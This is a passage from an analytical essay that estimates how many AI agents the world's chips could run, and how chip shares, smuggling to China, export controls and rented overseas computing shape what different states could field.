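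Li estimates that 33 million to 171 million agents could run at once on the most capable models. The estimate is 30 million to 60 million for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's large model, and about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. At the 57.5 agents per chip in Nvidia's test, running 1.9 billion agents would take about 33 million GB300s, roughly ten times the number of GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. This is only a rough guide to the stock behind Li's estimate, because Nvidia's test may not match Li's assumptions.

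An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as many hours as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The fleet of top models would therefore match the hours of about 140 million to 720 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek fleet would match the hours of 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The number of agents a stock of chips can run depends most on the choice of model. Li estimates that an agent on a top model needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can test how fast an open-weight model runs, but for closed models Li presumably had to infer hardware use from the price of an hour of an agent's work. If that price includes a large profit, the same chips could run more agents than he estimates.

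His totals also assume that all the chips run agents all the time. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye instead assume that only 20% of the computing serves paying customers, which would reduce the total to between 7 million and 34 million agents on top models. Delays in building data centers could also keep some of the chips idle beyond 2027.

These calculations don't measure how good the copies' work is. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's capability ranking. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, has argued that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results.

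A year earlier, Epoch AI had addressed a narrower question: how many human-equivalent "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could deploy on tasks that AI can already do. It estimated about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Li's range for top models is much narrower, but it covers uncertainty about hardware and leaves out most of the uncertainties that made Epoch's range so wide.

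### Why inference capacity grew faster than computing

*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposes a better unit for such counts than the H100-equivalent. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

Fast links matter partly because they let more chips share one set of weights. A server of eight H200 chips has about 1,130 GB of memory. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB, which leaves about 79 GB per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20,700 GB of memory and also needs only one set of weights, which leaves about 280 GB per chip.

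In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li combined the index with chip sales to get the growth figures mentioned earlier. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents per unit of arithmetic therefore rose by about 77% across the whole stock, old chips included, mainly because the new chips are much better suited to running agents.

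Epoch's May 2026 estimate of growth in inference capacity was lower, at 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model. Epoch expected memory speed to grow 4.1-fold a year, but arithmetic to become the limit in the long run. The two estimates use different measures, but both seem consistent with growth of three- to fivefold a year. The figure for a single year also depends heavily on which new chip design ships that year.

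A state that can't buy the newest chips could match its rival's growth in H100-equivalents with older designs and still fall behind in the number of agents it can run.

### Demand for tokens

The same May article, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, concluded that demand was growing much faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processes had been growing about tenfold a year, and a separate estimate put growth across all providers at about the same rate, while the number the world's chips could produce had been growing 3.4-fold a year.

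Epoch also estimated how many tokens software engineers might want. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch estimates is about a million output tokens per person per day. About 14 million engineers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. With the longest prompts, all the GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 500 million tokens a second.

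Epoch expected the price of tokens from large models to rise as a result, but it had not risen by September. Fortune (2026) reported that the effective price businesses paid had fallen since the start of August by 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic, and pointed to competition between the two companies and a price war in China. Even so, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) found in November that demand for chips still exceeded supply.

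The shortage might not last until the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected computing served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But continued fivefold growth would take the leading developers' revenue to only about $1 trillion. They leave open whether demand will catch up or companies will be left with a glut of agents.

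While chips are scarce, a government that wants a large fleet has to take them from paying customers, and a poorer government may be outbid altogether. A glut would help latecomers most, because they could buy or rent idle hardware.

### A tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the chips

The table illustrates the formula with three imaginary holders, using Li's projected stock for 2027. It does not estimate figures for any real country. It assumes that each holder has the same mix of chips as the world as a whole. The first two columns of results assume that a holder uses all its chips to run agents, and the last assumes that the armed forces get a tenth of them.

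| Share of the world's chips | Agents on the most capable models | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Military agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3–17 million | 190 million | 19 million |
| 1% | 330,000–1.7 million | 19 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.1% | 33,000–170,000 | 1.9 million | 190,000 |

With a thousandth of the world's chips, the smallest holder could still run about 1.9 million agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By Nvidia's figures for the GB300, these agents would draw about 31 megawatts, which a single data center can supply. If a military task needed 500,000 agents, this holder could run them on about a quarter of its chips, provided that DeepSeek V4 Pro was good enough for the task. It could not run that many agents with the most capable models.

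Comparing the sizes of two fleets of AI agents makes sense only if they run the same model. A leader with 72% of the chips could run between 24 million and 123 million agents on top models, while a holder with 10% could run 190 million on DeepSeek. The second fleet would be larger, but its size alone does not show that it would be stronger.

The table can also be wrong because of the age of the chips. At Nvidia's rates, 100,000 GB300s would run 5.75 million agents, while 100,000 H200s would run 140,000. A holder with mostly older chips might therefore belong one or even two rows lower than its share suggests.

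### Falling prices

Any limit of this kind weakens mainly because the cost of running the same ability keeps falling. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, far faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

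The best example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 1/725 of the cost.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. Costs fell fastest, by 75-fold a year, when a level of performance was new, and the decline had slowed to 4.7-fold a year by the time it was two years old. One explanation they offer is that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

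That premium makes these figures harder to apply to war. A state with a fixed stock of chips gains only when it needs less chip time for the same result, not when a company cuts its profit margin or somebody else buys better hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed this to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. It estimated that algorithms contribute about threefold a year, which is probably the most relevant figure for such a state.

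Other estimates of how fast prices fall are lower still. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for model quality, and found that prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The index is sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with the index's annual fall of 0.73 log points.

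Epoch tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, where buyers keep moving to harder tasks and longer reasoning. A state that knows what job it wants done can pick the cheapest model that does it, so in principle Epoch's measure is more relevant to it. But few military jobs resemble a multiple-choice test. Replying to Ord's argument about the burden of inference costs, Epoch AI gives two reasons why the fall in price may slow or look larger than it is: models can become too small for general work as agents, and benchmarks overstate the ability of small models trained on the output of larger ones.

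Much of the gain also comes from new models. A state that stole one set of weights in 2026 and never got another would benefit from better serving software, but not from newer, smaller models that do the same work with less computing. Most states can avoid this problem by using the open-weight models that companies keep releasing.

### Catching up with the leader's present fleet

Suppose that a leader has *k* times as many chips as another holder, and that the chip time needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *f* each year. If the leader's chips run *N* copies today, the other holder's run *N* ÷ *k*. With the same chips, the holder can run *f* times as many equally capable copies after one year and *f* to the power *t* as many after *t* years. It reaches *N* when *f* to the power *t* equals *k*, which gives

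*t = ln k ÷ ln f*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result in years. The first row, 7.2, lies between the two figures in Heim's commentary for the American lead over China.

| Leader's advantage in chips | Twofold gain a year | Threefold gain a year | Tenfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 times | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
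| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

The times are short because the gains compound. Multiplying the leader's advantage by ten adds only one year if the yearly gain is tenfold, and about two years if it is threefold. Chips that give a state a decisive advantage in a fixed task today may give it none by the end of the decade, even over rivals that never buy another chip.

The bottom row is the least reliable because it assumes a steady rate for up to ten years, while Epoch's data show the rate slowing as a given ability gets older. The first tenfold saving would probably come sooner than the table suggests and the third later.

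A holder that also adds chips catches up faster. If its capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, like the world's, and efficiency improved threefold a year, it would close a 7.2-fold gap in nine months, compared with 1.8 years from efficiency gains alone. This calculation uses the threefold figure rather than the 13-fold fall in prices because the fall in prices partly reflects better hardware, which the growth in capacity already includes.

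### Why the ratio stays open

All these times are for matching the leader's current fleet, but the leader will keep advancing. Tabarrok (2026) makes this point about competition between companies in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The best developers' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so he thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear.

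If both sides become *f* times more efficient each year, *f* drops out of the comparison. What remains is the growth of their stocks. With the leader's capacity growing by a factor of *g* a year and the other holder's by *h*, the ratio between their fleets after *t* years is

*k × (g ÷ h)^t*

If both chip stocks grow at the same rate, the leader's stock stays 7.2 times the size of the smaller holder's. The ratio rises if the smaller holder gets no new chips while the leader's stock grows 4.6-fold a year. With a tenfold efficiency gain each year, the smaller holder needs 0.9 years to match what the leader's original stock could run at the start, and by then the ratio is about 27. With a threefold gain each year, it needs 1.8 years, and the ratio is over 100.

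The leaders seem to be growing that fast. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A smaller state has to increase its purchases at that rate just to keep its share.

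Efficiency gains may also reach the leader first. Open-weight models usually lag closed ones by about four months. If other holders get more efficient models that late, the leader could run 2.4 times as many equally capable copies per chip as they can at Epoch's 13-fold annual rate of improvement, or 1.4 times as many at a threefold rate. A leader with 7.2 times the chips could then run 10 to 17 times as many copies in total.

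## Counts of who has the chips

The 7.2-fold US lead in these calculations matches a recent count of where AI chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Other counts of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things.

### Where the chips went

Epoch AI published these shares in October 2026, using customs records and estimates of China's own production. Customs records are useful here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so almost every chip crosses a border on its way to a buyer. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips but only about 10% of the computing power, so its average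 chip must be a little over half as fast as the world average.

Customs records show where a chip went but not who owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a count by owner. Epoch estimated total sales of chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, then divided them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centers. By these estimates, at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, Google alone owned about 25% (around 5 million H100-equivalents), and the five largest American cloud and internet companies together owned 71%.

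Counting chips by owner also doesn't show who uses them. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). For example, a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, is linked to the American company Oracle and to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Its chips count as Malaysian by location, American by owner if Oracle owns them, and Chinese by user to the extent that ByteDance uses them.

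### Smuggled chips

The ownership count leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI computing at the time.

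Isabel Juniewicz, who made the estimate, worked from both ends of the trade. At the export end, she added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and got about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Half of that computing power comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in hardware. She then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for unnoticed smuggling. Her central assumption is that 25% of smuggling becomes public, with a range from 10% to 80%. A hundred known chips would imply 125 smuggled chips at the 80% rate and a thousand at the 10% rate. No one has measured the rate, so Juniewicz drew partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The export-end estimate has a median of 530,000.

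At the Chinese end, she multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found dozens of dealers, and her model uses a range of 38 to 150 for 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After she adjusted for buyers who bypass dealers, the median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The two results overlap, which is mildly reassuring. Agreement with outside estimates is less reassuring because they are not independent of this one. The method of counting dealers comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization that put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips. Another estimate, of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, builds on the same work.

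Trade statistics are a better independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a plausible share of the total for one route, although not every server contains AI chips.

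### How much China can use

In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all the chips China can use, wherever they are. It adds up four sources and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The table rearranges those figures to show how the total grows as the definition of China's compute widens, and the last column compares them with a world total of 20 million.

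| Chips included | H100-equivalents added | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, plus Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese makers | 0.20 million | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies can use remotely | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

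The first row covers almost the same chips as Epoch's ownership count, and the third comes close to Epoch's import count. So the published figures mostly agree when they cover the same things. They also share data, since Zakaria took much of the sales information from Epoch.

Remote access is the largest addition after the first row and the least certain, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post story, also gives about 1 million for 2026. In peacetime these chips are as useful to China as any others for most inference. In a war with the United States, their owners could cut China off, so the total on Chinese soil, about 1.8 million, is probably the better guide to what its armed forces could rely on.

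Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, started instead from how much computing China's AI services need. He estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. If the chips serving these requests are busy 55% of the time, the work takes 431,000 of them. Training takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, close to Zakaria's total, which Corvino's article puts at about 2.7 million.

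This match is less impressive than it looks. By Corvino's own figures, the total would be 5.6 million if 10% of the chips were in use and 1.9 million if 30% were. The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle for part of the day or year. Dividing only the number of chips at work, which averages about 271,000 including training, by 20% gives about 1.4 million. That would cover the chips in the first two rows of the table but not the smuggled or rented ones. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

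### SemiAnalysis's larger figure

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry. How much computing that represents depends on the type of chip. An H100 draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, while the newer B200 draws roughly 1.8 and is about 2.5 times as fast. On those assumptions, 1.5 gigawatts of servers would come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s and 2.1 million if all were B200s. Both figures are well above Epoch's median for smuggling, though they cover most of another year.

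The public evidence is trade data. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China records it as coming from Taiwan, but Taiwan records it as going to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the export rules don't cover. But servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

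They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch's 660,000 for the years through 2025 gives about 1.3 million, near the bottom of the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. The claim is plausible, but the trade data alone don't establish it. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest flow goes through the United States, but they reserve the details for paying subscribers. Because their company sells these data, it benefits when readers think the public figures are incomplete.

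Legal imports could change the total just as quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so if Beijing let them all in, they would add about a third to the 1.8 million on the mainland. That is more computing power than Epoch estimates smugglers brought in during all of 2025.

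### Peak speed and usable inference

Counting chips by peak speed affects China's total more than most countries'. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk notes that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, the mainland's stock would rise from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100-equivalents.

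Peak speed probably overstates the performance of China's own chips. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and it is unclear how many of the chips reach their advertised speed. Chinese-made chips account for only about 900,000 of the 1.8 million, so this correction can't be as large as the one for the H20. China's share of the world total may still not be much higher than the counts suggest, because the newest Nvidia chips, most of which are in the United States, also do better on measures designed for inference.

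### Huawei's data center at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch estimated the chips at one Chinese site from satellite images. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its chips can draw. One zone had so few cooling towers that Epoch ruled it out for AI. In the other two, four apparently complete buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts.

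Epoch then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapor over a cooling tower, and another showed the colored ghosting that moving fans leave in satellite photographs. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026, and Epoch expected the fourth to start by December.

The chips can't be seen from above, so Epoch estimated their number from Huawei's sales, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. It arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. If each 910C counts as 0.76 H100s, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in all, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as many.

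Some of the inputs are rough. The estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that racks are about 76% full, a figure reported for the whole district rather than for Huawei's buildings. If the racks were completely full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 9% as many as Colossus 2. No reasonable change to these assumptions would bring the site close to Colossus 2.

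Still, 7% of the largest data center in the world can run a lot of copies. If Huawei's chips did as much inference for their rated speed as Nvidia's GB200s, the earlier calculations imply that Horinger could run about 5 million copies of Kimi K2.6 on short prompts, or about 130,000 on prompts of 128,000 tokens. Huawei's chips are probably less efficient, but even at a quarter of the GB200's efficiency they could run a million copies on short prompts.

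The gap between the two sites also doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that a list of more than 60 of the largest AI data centers covered only about 27% of the world's AI computing. Three of the sites were in China. Chinese sites are also harder to find, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on China's computing clusters as lower bounds.

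More such sites are planned. According to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would be nearly as large as Horinger is now. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

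### Everyone else

If 72% of the world's AI computing is in the United States and 10% in China, all other countries share the remaining 18%. A country with a tenth of that remainder would have 1.8% of the world's chips. If the world's stock of chips at the end of 2027 matches Li's projection, that country could run about 600,000 to 3 million agents on the most capable models. Some European countries, Gulf states or India could plausibly be in that range, though many of the chips on their territory may belong to foreign companies.

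Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, stress this difference between territory and ownership across 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions they track in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, as its companies hold one position while four are on its territory. Neither territory nor ownership alone gives a government control. A European ministry might be able to seize an American company's data center in an emergency, but it would then have to run the site without the owner's help.

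Cheap energy alone gives Gulf states little advantage. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modeled trade in computing among 85 countries for the World Bank and found that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%, because chips make up most of the cost and every country pays roughly the same price for them. Reliable regulation, access to finance and good relations with buyers matter more. In an April 2026 article on the war in Iran, Epoch AI also judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

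Russia, Iran and North Korea can't legally buy advanced American AI chips, so they have to rely on smuggling, older hardware or China. China is not much help for now, because Huawei has reportedly put off selling AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Liu and Turobov profile Russia but not Iran or North Korea. Epoch's list of smuggling cases covers only chips bound for China, so it doesn't show how many reach the other three countries.

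One dealer on the Chinese black market described a single order of 2,000 chips, which gives some idea of what a determined buyer can get. If the chips were H100s, they would fill 250 servers like the one described at the beginning. By the earlier figures for Kimi K2.6, those servers would have enough memory for about 125,000 short requests at once, or 7,500 requests of 128,000 tokens. A cluster of that size would be 0.01% of the world's chips, and a state could hide it fairly easily.

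### Chips for training, for inference or none

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) sorts countries into three groups that Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins proposed in 2024. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" has chips suited only to running them, and the "Compute Desert" has neither. Lehdonvirta and colleagues based the groups on cloud regions, which are clusters of data centers from which companies rent computing to the public. They found cloud regions in 39 countries and AI chips for rent in 30 of those countries. China and the United States together had 49 regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

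By this measure the two leaders have about half of the world total, compared with 82% in Epoch's import data. The figures differ largely because the survey counts each cloud region once, whether it contains a few hundred chips or a few hundred thousand. The survey also leaves out servers that governments and companies keep for their own use, so a country in the "desert" might still have a military data center.

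The line between North and South matters less for the argument about copies than it seems, because a state in the South can still run open-weight models, though not always the largest. Gomes notes that even a state in the desert could run small models on ordinary servers.

### The armed forces' share

None of these counts shows how many chips serve a country's armed forces. Corvino's demand estimate for ChinaTalk comes closest. It assigns 45,000 H100-equivalents to government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems combined, a little over half of what Horinger has. Corvino trusts this figure less than any other in the estimate because military AI leaves "essentially no public trace".

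Better counts of chips wouldn't show how much computing armed forces can use. They can rent chips that are recorded under a cloud company's name, or use a civilian data center for a week. The same is true in the United States, where the armed forces could draw on a much larger commercial stock.

The table above puts China's total between 1.2 million and 2.8 million, depending on the definition. The military share could plausibly be 1% or 20%, and that twentyfold difference matters far more than the less than threefold difference between definitions. The world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 72% of them in the United States. American forces would have about 144,000 if they used 1% of the domestic stock, while Chinese forces would have about 182,000 if they used 10% of the chips on the mainland.

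## The record of export controls and rented computing

American export controls offer the best test so far of whether the owners of chips can keep them from a determined state. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules several times, and each version has left Chinese companies some way to get the chips or use them.

| Date | American measure | What Chinese companies could still get |
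|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic speed and on links between chips | A800s and H800s, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Much stricter limits on arithmetic speed | H20s, with slow arithmetic and fast memory |
| April 2025 | Ban on H20 sales | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for H200s | Licensed H200s, as well as rentals |
| November 2026 | Licenses for data centers abroad that rent to Chinese companies on a large scale | Smaller rentals, and whatever Washington licenses |

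### Rules aimed at training

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. Its first rule restricted chips according to how fast they did arithmetic and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Both speeds matter most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 120,000 of each in a year. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then restricted these chips too.

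Neither rule limited memory speed, which usually matters more for inference. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that the H20 was still below the control threshold in early 2025, when a new American rule was about to cap imports of better chips by countries such as Switzerland.

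By April 2025, Chinese companies had bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, about 13 times as many as they had bought H800s. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 at roughly a million, five times Huawei's reported output of its Ascend 910B that year. In Nvidia's coding test, each H200 supported 1.4 agents. If an H20 could support as many, the H20s bought by April 2025 could run about 2 million agents at once, or about a million at half that rate. A policy meant to limit how many agents China could run would have blocked sales of the H20 first.

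The April 2025 ban on H20 sales came after most of those chips had arrived, and the Trump administration agreed to license sales again that summer. ChinaTalk thinks the ban also gave Chinese companies more reason to smuggle chips, and estimates that smuggling more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The arrival of faster chips probably contributed too, by making smuggling more worthwhile.

### Licensing the H200

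In January 2026 the United States eased its limits on selling China a much better chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell China the H200, its equivalents and some less advanced chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau now reviews each application on its merits.

The rule caps exports to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that this would allow about 890,000 chips. It calculates that exporting all of them would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference capacity by even more.

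The 250% increase is probably relative to the computing that China would otherwise have added during the year. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so 890,000 of them can add 250% only to a baseline of about 356,000 H100-equivalents or less. ChinaTalk puts the stock on Chinese soil at about 1.8 million, which the full cap would increase by about half.

A 50% increase is still large. At 1.4 agents per chip, 890,000 H200s could run about 1.2 million coding agents at once. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s would let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly has.

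Deliveries are much harder to establish than orders. By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research organization. ChinaTalk later described the orders as unconfirmed and "in regulatory limbo". The best indication of scale is the Reuters report, cited by Crawford, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had presumably cleared the American controls and were waiting for Beijing's approval. They would use up about two-thirds of the cap.

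IFP also objects to the sales because they use memory that American customers need. It estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s, and that the lost B200 production would have 1.7 times the processing power of the exported H200s. If exports reached the full cap, the loss would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that memory makers can't increase output at all, which is reasonable for a few months but less so for several years.

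### Renting chips that China cannot buy

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them in a data center abroad. For most of the period this was legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the bureau decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau repeated that view in 2014. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a license to buy such chips through a subsidiary in any country. A subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could still rent the chips from another company there.

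Chinese companies have made large and fairly open deals to rent computing abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equal to about 37,500 H100s. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a larger deal in Malaysia. Carnegie also reports that many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations have sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

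Nobody knows how much US computing Chinese companies rent through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts with the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent out computing, which leaves about 16 million, then subtracts those used by leading American AI developers, which leaves about 11 million. Sorting through the smaller buyers brings the figure to 9 million. This counts everything Chinese companies could rent, so it is very weak evidence of how much they do rent.

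The lower figure adds up reported deals, and King thinks the true total is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's median of about a million seems reasonable to me, since the press must have missed some deals. Before the November rule, the South China Morning Post expected the total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews.

The Chinese business magazine Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), describes a common compromise in which companies train models in Southeast Asia and run them in China. The technology site TechSpot reports that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia chips for training but increasingly use domestic ones for inference. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. ChinaTalk doubted that the rented chips were much use for large-scale training, because of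 network delays, but the Caijing and TechSpot accounts suggest otherwise.

On that evidence, losing the rentals would hurt training first, but training that moved back to China would compete with inference for the chips there. Some companies also want foreign chips for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a report that Moonshot was mainly looking for inference capacity in Europe.

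### Megaspeed

Whether a deal counts as renting or smuggling depends on where the chips end up and who controls them, which an exporter can't easily check. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) recounts what followed.

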